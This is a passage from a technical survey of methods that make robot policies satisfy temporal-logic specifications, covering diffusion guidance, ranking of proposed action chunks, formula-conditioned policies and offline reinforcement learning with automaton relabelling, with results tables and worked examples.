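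Wang and colleagues (2022) use the formula differently in their work on temporal logic imitation. Their robot learns a separate motion for each stage of a task and follows a plan derived from an LTL formula to choose which motion to run. When the task is to carry soup on a spoon, for example, the stage "soup on the spoon" ends where the spoon tips too far. A competent demonstrator never goes near that point, so the recordings do not show where it is. The robot therefore learns the boundaries online, from runs in which it leaves a stage too early, and corrects its motions to stay inside them. It spills some soup while learning, so the method is unsuitable where a single failure is unacceptable.

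### A gradient while the policy generates actions

A diffusion policy builds each chunk in many small steps, and each step is an opportunity to push the chunk towards satisfying a formula. If aᵏ is the chunk with k steps of noise left to remove and s is the robot's current state, the guided update is

aᵏ⁻¹ = μ(aᵏ, s, k) + λ∇J(aᵏ) + σₖε.

The first term is the network's own step. J is the robustness of the states that the chunk is expected to lead to, and its gradient ∇J is the change in the actions that raises the robustness fastest. The weight λ sets how strongly this gradient changes the actions, and σₖε is the usual random noise. The network's weights stay the same, so a user can change the formula between runs.

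Suppose the rule is to stay at least 1 m from zone c, the actions are target positions, and the current chunk would pass 0.8 m from the zone, giving a robustness of −0.2. Moving the closest point 1 cm outwards raises the robustness by 1 cm, so with λ = 0.05 each update pushes that point 5 cm outwards. Meanwhile, the network's own step pulls the chunk towards the recorded routes. If some of these routes pass 1.2 m from the zone, the chunk can settle on one of them. If they all pass at 0.8 m, a weak push doesn't fix the violation, and a strong push produces a movement unlike any in the recordings.

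#### States and actions together

In *LTLDoG* (2024), Feng, Luan and colleagues apply guidance to a model that generates future states as well as actions. One version scores the generated states directly against an LTLf formula, and the other uses a network trained to estimate the score. Both versions satisfied temporal formulas much more often than unguided diffusion in a simulated maze and on a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block. SafeDiffuser, an earlier method for avoiding unsafe regions, could make only small local changes to a path and failed to find detours round those regions.

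Feng and colleagues report that some generated plans satisfy the formula but lead to runs that violate it, because a separate low-level controller may not follow the plan exactly.

#### Guidance through a learned world model

Many current policies generate only actions, so there are no states to score. Zoellner and colleagues therefore train a second network, a world model, on the same demonstrations as the policy to predict the next state from the current state and action. They apply it repeatedly to predict the states for a chunk of actions, then use the chain rule to compute the gradient of robustness with respect to those actions. After the last denoising step, they apply a few more gradient steps to the finished chunk.

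In the can-moving task, the rule was to keep the can within 5° of upright. The demonstrations included both upright and tilted carries. A second baseline generated several chunks with the unguided policy and picked the one with the highest predicted robustness. Each method had 50 runs:

| Method | Average tilt | Task success | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided policy | 8.51° | 100% | 84% |
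| Best of several chunks | 8.42° | 98% | 82% |
| Guided policy | 1.93° | 100% | 4% |

Picking the best chunk barely helped, although it used the same robustness score, because it can only choose among the policy's proposals, whereas the gradient can change them. The 4% violation rate is two runs out of 50, so at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as about 12%. It also comes from only one task and one formula.

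That formula suits the method because the robot can satisfy it one chunk at a time, by keeping the can upright in each. "Eventually reach the dock" cannot be divided this way. If the dock is 20 seconds away and the world model predicts two seconds ahead, no chunk can satisfy the formula, and the gradient then points straight at the dock even if a wall is in the way. Zoellner and colleagues name long tasks as the main open problem for most guidance methods of this kind.

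#### Guiding many robots at once

*Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (Eappen, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) trains a diffusion model on 10,000 trajectories of a single robot and uses it to plan for a whole team. Each robot has its own formula. The guidance combines the robustness gradient with a second gradient that penalises plans the robots' controller cannot follow when other robots are nearby.

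Their planner also checks its output because, according to the paper, earlier guided planners succeeded only 50–80% of the time even with one robot. It generates eight joint plans at a time, keeps the one with the highest exact robustness, and accepts each robot's plan once its score is clearly positive. It then tries again for the remaining robots, up to 40 times in all.

With 32 simulated car-like robots, the full method's success rate was at least 84% on every type of task. Two baselines planned for each robot separately and ignored the others. The first, a single-robot version of the guided planner, averaged less than 79%, and the second, an exact planner, averaged 64%. Collisions caused 10.9% of runs to fail for the full method, 27.5% for the single-robot version and 34.4% for the exact planner. The full method planned in about a second, compared with more than ten for the exact planner,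 but its routes were about 48% longer. With 128 robots on a larger map, only 42% of runs were free of collisions.

### Choosing among proposed actions

Guidance needs a score that changes as the robot gets closer to its goal, as distance to the dock does. But the natural robustness of the proposition "the light is on" is 1 when the light is on and −1 when it is off, so a hand that just misses the switch scores the same as one moving away from it, and the gradient is zero in both cases.

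*Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* replaces robustness with a learned prediction. A network receives the state, the current label and a proposed chunk, and estimates which propositions will hold when the label next changes, which may be long after the chunk ends. Its training targets come from the demonstrations, which show what each movement eventually led to. The formula is not used to train either this network or the policy.

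When the robot acts, the policy proposes several chunks, and an automaton for the formula turns the predictions into scores. An automaton state that is d transitions from acceptance has the value γᵈ, and a state from which acceptance is impossible has the value 0. A chunk's score is the average value of the states it may lead to. Take the warehouse task with a still needed and γ = 0.9. "Done" is worth 1, "b needed" 0.9, "a needed" 0.81 and "failed" 0:

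| Predicted next event | Score |
|---|---|
| Dock for certain | 0.81 |
| Shelf 80%, dock 20% | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.882 |
| Shelf 99%, zone c 1% | 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 |

The robot avoids the useless trip to the dock, but it chooses a 1% chance of entering the forbidden zone over a 20% chance of a harmless detour, because the score weighs safety against progress. The network also predicts each proposition separately, and the method multiplies the results as if they were independent. If the shelf and the dock each have a probability of 0.5, it calculates a 25% chance that the robot will be at both at once, which is impossible.

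#### Why leaving the formula out of training helps

A policy that takes the formula as an input needs training examples of formulas. Ten propositions allow 10⁵ = 100,000 ordered five-step instructions, which is too many to demonstrate. The runtime method needs demonstrations of only the individual behaviours.

The first test used 10,000 recordings of a simulated point moving to one of four coloured regions. No recording deliberately visited two regions in a row. The method satisfied every instruction of one to five goals, in all 50 runs of each. It also scored 100% on three harder formulas: a long sequence with prerequisites, a choice between two sequences of eight visits, and an endless patrol, scored over two rounds. DOPPLER, a 2025 method that learns a value for each formula, scored 18%, 12% and 60% on these formulas. LTLDoG and a baseline that used the same policy but ranked chunks by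 robustness both scored 0% on all three.

The second test, CALVIN, has a simulated arm with a switch, a button, a drawer and a sliding door. The policy learned from six hours of recorded human play and saw camera images, while the prediction network read the simulator's exact state. On six instructions that combined several behaviours, the method averaged 94.3%. On single goals, LTLDoG and TeLoGraF, a planner that takes the formula as an input, generated states that satisfied the formula every time, but the robot rarely satisfied it when it carried out the accompanying actions. For example, the models generated states in which the drawer closes, but not the movement needed to close it.

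Robustness remains useful for rules with a meaningful margin. The runtime method can optionally adjust the chosen chunk by following a robustness gradient through a learned dynamics model. On three tasks with an extra rule, such as keeping the gripper open while closing the drawer, the share of runs that completed the task and obeyed the rule rose from 14% to 92.7% with this step.

For the third test, the researchers recorded 130 demonstrations with a real UR5e arm, which picked up a box of crackers, poured from it into one or both of two bowls, and put it down. The method beat the robustness-ranking baseline on tasks with 20 trials each. It also completed three rounds of pouring left then right in all five trials, although with so few trials the failure rate could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. The controller looks only one event ahead, and the paper states that it does not guarantee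 that the formula will be satisfied.

### The formula as an input

The remaining methods give the network the formula as an input, along with camera images or the robot's state. The policy learns to follow formulas during training instead of being steered at run time. LTL2Action does the same for a policy trained online, which can learn by trial and error how to satisfy a formula. An offline policy cannot experiment, so the recordings it learns from must pair formulas with runs that satisfy them.

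#### TeLoGraF

In *TeLoGraF* (2025), Meng and Fan encode an STL formula as a graph and train a model to generate a matching trajectory. Of the versions they built, the one using diffusion satisfied the most formulas. The flow-matching version did worse on a car-like vehicle and a Panda arm, which Meng and Fan tentatively attribute to nonlinear motion. A faster variant satisfied about as many formulas as the flow-matching version in a tenth of the time. On the Panda arm, this variant was 123.6 times faster than gradient ascent on robustness and 60.7 times faster than a method that repeatedly samples trajectories and refines the best, and it satisfied more formulas than either.

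#### LTLDiff

*LTLDiff* uses LTLf formulas for teams of up to four simulated arms. A language model writes ten candidate formulas from a description of the task and then selects one. The chosen formula influences the motion planner that generates the demonstrations, becomes an input to the diffusion policy, and guides sampling through a network trained to predict a useful correction. Separate policies for each of 11 tasks learned from 50, 100 or 150 demonstrations. The table gives success rates for five of the tasks with 150:

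| Task | Plain diffusion | LTLDoG's estimator | LTLDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a barrier, two arms | 58% | 84% | 96% |
| Align a camera, three arms | 19% | 55% | 67% |
| Stack a cube, one arm | 44% | 32% | 21% |
| Stack three cubes, three arms | 22% | 14% | 7% |
| Pass a shoe along, four arms | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The average rose for every team size, but the formula made three of the 11 tasks harder at this data size: the two cube tasks above and passing a shoe between two arms. The results provide little evidence about whether the policies understand formulas, because each policy trained on a single task, so its formula input never changed and carried no information. The encoding also averages the two sides of an operator, so (¬b) U a, "stay away from the dock until reaching the shelf", becomes the same vector as a U (¬b), which has a different meaning.

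The formulas can be wrong. For lifting a piece of meat, the language model generated G(grasped → X F lifted), which means "whenever the arm holds the meat, the meat is lifted at some later step". On a finite run, X is false at the last step because no step follows. A run that ends with the meat held in the air, as the task requires, therefore violates the formula. The experiments did not expose this error because they measured success by the height of the meat.

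#### Logic-VLA

*Logic-VLA* adds an STL formula to the images and the spoken-style instruction that a drone policy already receives. Training has three steps:

1. A graph network learns to encode formulas by predicting the robustness of recorded runs.
2. The policy copies 8,886 recorded runs that satisfy their formulas.
3. The policy learns from 13,494 pairs of runs with the same task and similar starting points, where one run satisfies the formula and the other violates it.

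The third step widens the gap between how well the policy fits the satisfying run and how well it fits the violating one. The gap could widen even if the policy fit both runs less well, as long as its fit to the violating run declined more. To discourage this, an extra penalty applies whenever the policy fits the satisfying run less well than it did after imitation learning.

The last row of the earlier table shows the result on familiar formulas: 82.0% satisfaction and 89.0% task success, so between 71% and 82% of runs must have achieved both. On formulas with new numbers, satisfaction rose from the base policy's 50.0% to 74.8%, and on three entirely new structures it rose from 56.8% to 82.0%. Satisfaction on the new structures matched that on familiar formulas partly because the base policy already satisfied the new structures more often. Training removed 69% of violations on familiar formulas,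 50% with new numbers and 58% with new structures, so it helped less on unfamiliar formulas.

Writing the formula into the text instruction also worked, but less well, with 66.5% on familiar formulas and 70.1% with new numbers. All the formulas set limits on the drone's three coordinates, and the simulator moved the drone by updating its position directly, which leaves out most of the difficulty of flying.

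#### A formula instead of an instruction

*Beyond Natural-Language Instructions* replaces a VLA's text instruction with a formula written over relations such as "the cup is on the tray". Its encoder preserves the order of each relation's arguments, and attention layers link parts of the formula to parts of the image. The vision-language backbone first trains for 50,000 updates on robot data from four benchmarks, learning to predict actions and to match each formula to the meaning of the corresponding instruction. A flow-matching policy then trains on each benchmark, for 30,000 updates on CALVIN.

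With formulas as input, the extra pretraining raised the share of CALVIN trials in which the policy completed five subtasks in a row from 30.8% to 62.3%. The share was 48.6% with ordinary instructions, and 54.5% when the backbone had seen the same robot data without the matching step. However, CALVIN gives the policy one subtask at a time, so these figures measure how reliably the arm moves, not whether the policy can follow a five-part formula.

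On LIBERO-Mem, the policy, which had no memory, completed 65% of trials when given the whole formula and 45% when given instructions. The largest gains were in rearranging bowls using an empty plate, where the order matters and the current view shows how far the robot has got.

The hardest test used 128 new STL formulas for a simulated Panda arm. A policy generated up to 256 candidate trajectories, and a formula counted as solved if any candidate satisfied it:

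| Candidates | TeLoGraF | Text instruction | Formula, no pretraining | Formula, pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | 4.2% | 14.8% | 18.8% |
| 256 | 53.9% | 37.0% | 48.4% | 59.6% |

TeLoGraF planned without new images, so its column is only a rough comparison. Its 256 candidates per formula left 46% of the formulas unsolved. If each candidate had a 3.9% chance of success on every formula, almost all the formulas would have been solved. The failures are therefore concentrated on particular formulas, where generating more candidates is unlikely to help much. The pretrained policy solved every single-goal formula but only 39% of those with several goals. Each policy was trained once, and all tests were in simulation.

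### Formulas written by a vision-language model

*STeP* also starts from images and an instruction, but it does not train a policy to follow formulas. A vision-language model, GPT-5.4, writes an STL formula using a fixed library of predicates. The system splits the formula into subtasks and attaches the permanent safety rules to each. A planner finds a path for the current subtask, and a controller running ten times a second follows it while trying to keep robustness high over the next 1.6 seconds. If the robot breaks a rule or misses a deadline, the model receives the record of robustness values and writes a new plan.

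The tests covered 49 simulated manipulation tasks with extra requirements, such as keeping out of a region or waiting before a movement. The baselines were SmolVLA, an ordinary VLA, and a version of STeP in which the model wrote a cost function instead of a formula. The table shows how often each completed the task and met every requirement:

| Requirement | SmolVLA | Cost function | STeP |
|---|---|---|---|
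| Spatial | 22% | 17% | 74% |
| Logical | 25% | 67% | 100% |
| Temporal | 0% | 0% | 73% |
| Combined | 0% | 0% | 86% |
| All | 14% | 20% | 80% |

The cost-function version is a more informative baseline than SmolVLA, which works from images while STeP reads exact object positions from the simulator. On standard tasks without extra requirements, STeP scored 82%, well below the 97% reported for π₀.₅, the VLA on which Logic-VLA builds. STeP coped much better when the researchers moved the objects, because it plans from their current positions. On a real UR3e arm, it beat the cost-function version in all four types of task, by up to 45 percentage points.

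The robustness record also helped the system recover from failure. When a bottle blocked a drawer, in 11 of 20 trials STeP determined that it had to remove the bottle, compared with 4 of 20 without the record. But monitoring can only reveal violations of the formula that the model wrote. If the model mistranslates "wait until the tray is empty", the robot can satisfy the formula and still fail to do what the user asked.

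### New formulas, computing cost and missing behaviour

The place where the formula enters determines what a user can change later and what the robot has to compute:

| Method | New formulas | Extra work at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in training | Needs retraining, unless the formula is also an input | None |
| Gradient during sampling | Any formula with a useful margin, over a short horizon | A prediction and a gradient at each denoising step |
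| Ranking proposed chunks | Any order of known propositions, if the robot can perform each behaviour | Several chunks and predictions per decision |
| Formula as input | Formulas similar to those in training | Encoding the formula |

The policy in *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions* takes about 0.1 seconds per decision, whereas Eappen and colleagues' method takes about a second to produce a complete plan. If a robot always works under the same rules, it makes sense to do the extra computation once, during training, but the sampling and ranking methods are a better fit if it gets a new rule every day.

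The methods also differ when no demonstrated behaviour satisfies the formula. Suppose every recorded carry tilts the can by at least 10° and the rule allows 5°. A policy that takes the formula as an input, such as Logic-VLA, would have no example in its training data that satisfies this rule. Ranking picks the chunk with the best score, but that chunk still breaks the rule. A gradient can push the can upright, but only into movements that neither the policy nor the world model was trained on, where their predictions are least reliable.

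These policies always produce an action and never report that the task is impossible, whereas formal synthesis can show that no controller exists. STeP comes closest, since it detects a missed deadline and, in the drawer test, stopped after replanning three times.

### From a satisfactory plan to a satisfactory run

Eappen and colleagues note that accepting a plan certifies only the plan, and the robot may not follow it exactly.

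A limit on how far the robot strays from the plan would be enough for a proof, because robustness measures how much error a run can tolerate. Suppose every basic statement compares the robot's distance from a fixed place with a threshold. If the plan has a robustness of 0.3 m and the robot stays within 0.2 m of it at every moment, the run has a robustness of at least 0.1 m and therefore satisfies the formula.

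The same argument works for a learned world model, with its prediction error in place of the tracking error. But no one has established a limit on either error for the policies described above. Eappen and colleagues encourage plans that the robots can follow and measure the outcome in tests, and the world model used for the can task is a neural network with no bound on its error. For a drawer or a light switch, there may be no distance to measure, and a small error in the movement can determine whether the drawer closes.

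## Offline reinforcement learning with temporal logic

A policy trained to imitate recordings can only produce movements like those in the recordings. Offline reinforcement learning also learns from recordings, but it aims to combine parts of different runs into a better one, which researchers call stitching.

Suppose the warehouse log contains two kinds of run. In a stock check, the robot drives from the hall to the shelf and back to the hall. In a collection, it drives from the hall to the dock. No run satisfies F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬c, so the log contains no delivery to copy. But it does contain every move a delivery needs, and both kinds of run pass through the hall.

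The learner still has to infer that these moves together make a delivery. Every recorded drive to the dock happened while *a* was still needed, so none of them completed the task or earned its reward.

### Relabelling a dataset with an automaton

Because the automaton does not affect how the robot moves, counterfactual experience also works on a fixed log. The learner copies each recorded transition (s, a, s′) once for every automaton state q:

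((s, q), a, (s′, δ(q, L(s′)))),

with the reward that the automaton would have paid. The three recorded moves become:

| Recorded move | With a needed | With b needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hall to shelf | Now b needed, reward 0 | Still b needed, reward 0 |
| Shelf to hall | Cannot occur | Still b needed, reward 0 |
| Hall to dock | Still a needed, reward 0 | Done, reward 1 |

With γ = 0.9, the last move gives the hall a value of 1 when *b* is needed. The shelf then has a value of 0.9, and the hall has a value of 0.81 when *a* is needed. The learner has found how to make the delivery, even though the recorded data don't include one.

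Pairing each of 1,000 logged transitions with each of an automaton's four states gives up to 4,000 product transitions. If a run ends on delivery or failure, the copies that start in "done" or "failed" are no use for learning, which leaves 2,000. A few of these start from pairs that cannot occur, such as the shelf paired with the state where *a* is still needed, and can be left out of training. For a new formula over the same propositions, the designer only has to relabel the log.

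The relabelled copies add no new evidence about the dynamics. If the robot slid into zone c in one of ten recorded attempts at a corner, the relabelled data contain four slides in 40 attempts. A designer who treated those as 40 independent attempts would compute a confidence interval about half as wide as it should be.

Relabelling also cannot supply a move that the log lacks. Suppose every stock check ends at the shelf, where a technician switches the robot off. The log then contains no move away from the shelf, and copying it four times does not create one. The automaton shows that the robot should go to b next, but the data contain no route from a to b. If moves always have the same outcome, a single recorded drive from the shelf to the hall, on any errand, would supply the missing route.

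### Values for actions nobody recorded

A neural network will still give an estimate for driving away from the shelf, and choosing the highest such estimate leads to the overestimation described earlier. Suppose ten unrecorded actions are each worth 0.5, and the network's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The highest of the ten estimates is then about 0.65 on average. When the only reward is 1 for completing the task, the designer can cap all estimates at 1, but the cap doesn't correct an estimate of 0.65 for an action worth 0.5.

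Zheng's *Analysis and method comparsion of online and offline reinforcement learning* describes two standard remedies. Conservative Q-learning adds a term to the training loss that lowers value estimates for unrecorded actions and raises them for recorded ones. Implicit Q-learning evaluates only recorded actions. It estimates what the better recorded actions achieve in each state, then trains the policy to copy recorded actions, with more weight on the better ones. Both remedies also work on relabelled data, but neither can find a route missing from the log.

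### Option values from progress through a formula

Feng, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Meets Options*, apply value learning to a product MDP. In their method, DOPPLER, the second half of each state is the part of the formula that remains to be satisfied. An option here is a short segment of states and actions, and a diffusion model trained on the recordings generates the options. Training repeats these steps:

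1. Take a segment from the recordings and, independently, a formula from the training set or a partly completed version of one.
2. Label the segment and work out what remains of the formula at its end. The reward is 1 if the segment completes the formula, −1 if it violates it and 0 otherwise, with later rewards discounted.
3. Generate several options from the segment's last state and take the highest estimated value among them.
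4. Move the estimate for the original segment towards its reward plus that discounted value.

Step 2 is the relabelling described above, with formulas in place of automaton states. Step 3 limits overestimation, because the maximum covers only segments that resemble the data. To act, the robot generates options, executes the one with the highest value and then plans again.

DOPPLER makes the options it generates more varied, so that the robot has more to choose from. It does this during generation by increasing the determinant of a matrix of the options' similarities. For two options with similarity c, the determinant is 1 − c², so it is 0.19 for c = 0.9 and 1 for c = 0. On unseen formulas in a large maze, successful runs took an average of 517 steps with this technique, 647 without it, and 906 when the gradient of the value estimate guided generation instead.

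Feng and colleagues trained on recordings that did not come from experts at the tasks. They tested 200 random formulas in each maze and 36 in PushT, the block-pushing task on which they had also tested LTLDoG. These are the PushT results:

| Method | Satisfied, familiar formulas | Satisfied, unseen formulas | Task score, unseen formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy without a formula | 21.8% | 32.8% | 0.385 |
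| LTLDoG, better of two versions | 71.9% | 62.9% | 0.353 |
| DOPPLER | 87.4% | 94.1% | 0.432 |

The unseen formulas were probably easier, since even the policy that ignored the formula satisfied more of them. They also shared a template with the training formulas. DOPPLER did much worse on the longer formulas in the runtime-composition tests described in the previous section.

A four-legged robot then had to visit two places in order in a real room, avoiding a different place on each leg. In some runs, someone picked it up and put it down elsewhere:

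| Room | LTLDoG | LTLDoG, robot moved | DOPPLER | DOPPLER, robot moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 70% | 45% | 95% | 95% |
| Office | 30% | 15% | 95% | 85% |

Each method had 80 runs, about 20 per condition, so a 95% success rate is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 25%. LTLDoG plans once and DOPPLER replans, so the comparison does not show how much the learned values contributed. DOPPLER's few failures typically occurred in areas the recordings did not cover. Feng and colleagues note more generally that the method may find no suitable option if fragments of the data cannot be combined into the required behaviour.

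The reward also lets the learner trade safety for speed. With γ = 0.99, an option that after 10 steps succeeds in 85% of cases and violates the formula in the rest has an expected discounted return of 0.90 × (0.85 − 0.15) ≈ 0.63. A certain success after 60 steps has a return of 0.55, so the learner chooses the risky option.

### A transformer conditioned on robustness

The STL-conditioned decision transformer of Guo and colleagues predicts actions without estimating values. A decision transformer is a sequence model that predicts the next action from recent states, recent actions, and the total reward still to come. During training, that total comes from the rest of the recorded run. When the robot acts, the user sets a high target, and the model predicts the action that tended to precede such a total.

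Guo and colleagues add two inputs at each step: the robustness of the run so far and the robustness of the rest. The user sets a target for the second, usually a small positive number. Unlike a reward target, this target has no simple update rule. With reward, if 10 units remain and the robot earns 3, 7 remain. But if the lowest margin over the rest of the run is 0.2 and the current margin is also 0.2, the lowest margin after this step could be anything from 0.2 upwards. The user therefore has to set the target for every step in advance.

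The data came from DSRL, a public benchmark for offline safe reinforcement learning, and covered simulated balls, cars, drones and four-legged robots. In Run, the robot must stay between two boundaries and, if it exceeds a speed limit, slow down within five steps. In Circle, it must return within five steps whenever it leaves a safe region. Reach adds a goal. The table gives the share of runs that satisfied the formula, from 20 test runs for each of three training runs in each environment:

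| Policy | Run | Circle | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded runs | 20.0% | 8.5% | 3.5% |
| Cloning only the satisfying runs | 78% | 49% | 34% |
| Decision transformer with a cost instead of robustness | 92% | 49% | – |
| Simpler network with both robustness inputs | 79% | 80% | 65% |
| Full method | 97% | 86% | 76% |

The full method clearly beat cloning only the satisfying runs, so the runs that don't satisfy the formula are useful too. Removing the future-robustness input did more harm than removing the past-robustness input. Multiplying one part of the formula by 10 or 100 had little effect, and satisfaction in Run stayed between 96% and 99%, although such rescaling can change which part of a formula determines the robustness.

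The Reach task is a weaker test of ordering than its description suggests. Guo and colleagues describe it as reaching two goals in sequence, but the published formula contains F(¬B U A). This expression holds as soon as the robot reaches A, so it doesn't require the robot to visit B or follow any order.

Four baselines that combined offline reinforcement learning with a cost limit satisfied the formula in only 30% to 41% of runs on the Run task and 0% to 72% on Circle. The cost depended on the previous five steps, but these methods estimate values from the current state. None of the four had an automaton that counts to five, which would have supplied the missing memory, so their results are not good evidence against value learning with automata.

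Conditioning on success also has a weakness that value learning avoids. Suppose that in 100 recorded runs, 90 robots took a shortcut that led into zone c half the time, and 10 took a safe detour. Of the 55 runs that satisfied the formula, 45 used the shortcut. A policy that copies the satisfying runs therefore takes the shortcut 82% of the time and enters the zone in 41% of its runs. Value learning estimates a 50% chance of success for the shortcut and 100% for the detour, so its policy takes the detour.

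### An automaton in the training loss

Ansarifard and colleagues leave the recordings and their rewards unchanged and add the formula to the training loss of a transformer policy:

L = α L_φ + (1 − α) L_D.

L_D measures how badly the model predicts the recorded sequences. To compute L_φ, the model generates several complete runs, and a differentiable version of the formula's automaton calculates its probability of accepting each one. L_φ is −log of the average probability, so it is 0.69 for an average of 0.5 and 4.6 for an average of 0.01. At each step of a run, the model passes on its choice as a vector with nearly all the weight on one option, which keeps the whole calculation differentiable.

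They tested the loss on a grid with bombs and coloured goals, using two kinds of model. A Decision Transformer aims for a chosen total reward, whereas a Trajectory Transformer predicts whole sequences of states, actions and rewards. They tried seven values of α between 0.01 and 0.8. The table gives satisfaction rates:

| Model and rule | Without the logic loss | With the best α |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer, avoid bombs | 0% | 100% (α = 0.8) |
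| Decision Transformer, avoid bombs and reach a goal | 0% | 100% (α = 0.8) |
| Trajectory Transformer, avoid bombs | 35.3% | 49.9% (α = 0.8) |
| Trajectory Transformer, avoid bombs and reach a goal | 1.8% | 4.7% (α = 0.1) |

For the Decision Transformer, weights up to 0.4 changed nothing, and at 0.6 the robot avoided the bombs but never reached a goal. The jump to 100% may be less impressive than it looks. The grid has one starting cell and the policy always picks the most likely action, so if moves are deterministic, every test run of a trained policy follows the same route.

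Ansarifard and colleagues cannot yet explain why the Trajectory Transformer improved so little. One possible reason is that it predicts states as well as actions, so training can lower L_φ either by making the model choose safer actions or by making it predict safer states for the same actions. Only L_D discourages the latter, and its weight is just 0.2 when α = 0.8.

All of these results come from the training loss. The paper's method section mentions additional test-time techniques, but the experiments use none of them. For example, an automaton could rule out any action that the model predicts will lead to a bomb. Ansarifard and colleagues leave this kind of constrained decoding to future work. It would make the predicted run obey the rule, but the real run would obey it only as far as the predictions are right.

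### Whether offline learning suits safety-critical robots

Manganaris and colleagues consider offline learning and temporal logic a natural combination for safety-critical settings, because the robot does not have to explore during training. This leaves the harder questions of where the data come from and how to tell whether the finished policy is safe.

In the DSRL experiments, between 80% and 96.5% of the recorded runs violated the formula, so the model had plenty of examples of both outcomes. A log from a well-run warehouse would contain almost no violations. If every driver brakes 3 m from zone c at 2 m/s, the log contains no evidence of whether braking at 2.5 m would still be in time. A learner that stays close to the data will also brake at 3 m, which is safe, but it has no basis for judging situations where the robot is already closer. The log may also contain no examples of rare dangers,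 and an offline learner cannot collect more runs.

Relabelling helps in a common case, when an area's label changes after the data were collected. Suppose an area becomes zone c this year because people have started working there. Last year's runs through it harmed nobody, but they are violations under the new labels, and they show how robots come to enter the area and how quickly they can stop beside it. Relabelling cannot produce examples of a collision or a fall that never happened.

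An engineer also has to estimate how often the new policy π will satisfy the formula without running it. One method reweights the N recorded runs:

P(φ) ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ · [run i satisfies φ], with wᵢ = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ, qₜ)/π_β(aₜ | sₜ).

The bracket is 1 or 0, and the unknown transition probabilities cancel in the weight, but the engineer needs to know or estimate the behaviour policy π_β. In the earlier example, π is deterministic and π_β agrees with it 90% of the time. For a task of ten steps, about 3,500 of 10,000 recorded runs match π throughout, which is enough for a good estimate. For 100 steps, the log most likely contains no match, in which case the estimate is 0. If it does contain a match that satisfies the formula, that run has a weight of about 37,600, and the estimated probability is at least 3.8, above the maximum of 1.

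A learned model or value function could give an estimate for longer tasks, but it may be wrong about the same unrecorded actions as the policy. Tests of the three methods above avoided this problem by running the trained policies in a simulator or on a robot. Such runs matter for training as well as for the final check, because only they revealed that the robot never reached a goal with α = 0.6 and always did with α = 0.8. Zheng notes that offline algorithms are generally more sensitive to such settings than online ones, and that choosing the settings reliably without interaction is still a research problem.

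None of the three methods comes with a proof that the trained policy satisfies its formula, so a robot trained offline would still need a shield, a verified backup controller or supervised trials before it worked near people.

### Why there are so few methods

The only offline reinforcement learning methods that Manganaris and colleagues found to report were those of Feng's and Guo's teams, and they called the direction "underexplored". They say there are few methods for product MDPs because rewards for LTL are complex to define. This can be only part of the explanation, because researchers had already worked out suitable rewards for online methods, and relabelling a log with those rewards is straightforward for a task that ends.

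The available data probably matter as much. DSRL was not designed for temporal rules, so Guo and colleagues had to construct new costs for their baselines. For Reach, they could not find a cost that captured the rule precisely. Feng and colleagues observe that earlier offline methods typically required known dynamics, handled only some formulas, or needed a dataset with the events already labelled.

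Later work has added a few methods. Besides the logic loss, Ansarifard and colleagues cite a Trajectory Transformer that uses rewards based on automaton states. The vision-language labelling method from Parac's team has an offline mode, and *LTLDiff* also learns offline, but without estimating values.

Manganaris and colleagues propose starting with datasets that already include rewards and automaton states, then moving to standard datasets, with specifications mined from the data as extra guidance. Their most ambitious goal is a policy that can follow any specification after learning from imperfect runs that need not follow any specification themselves. DOPPLER already does a limited version of this, for formulas that a finite run can show to be true or false and that resemble those in its training set.
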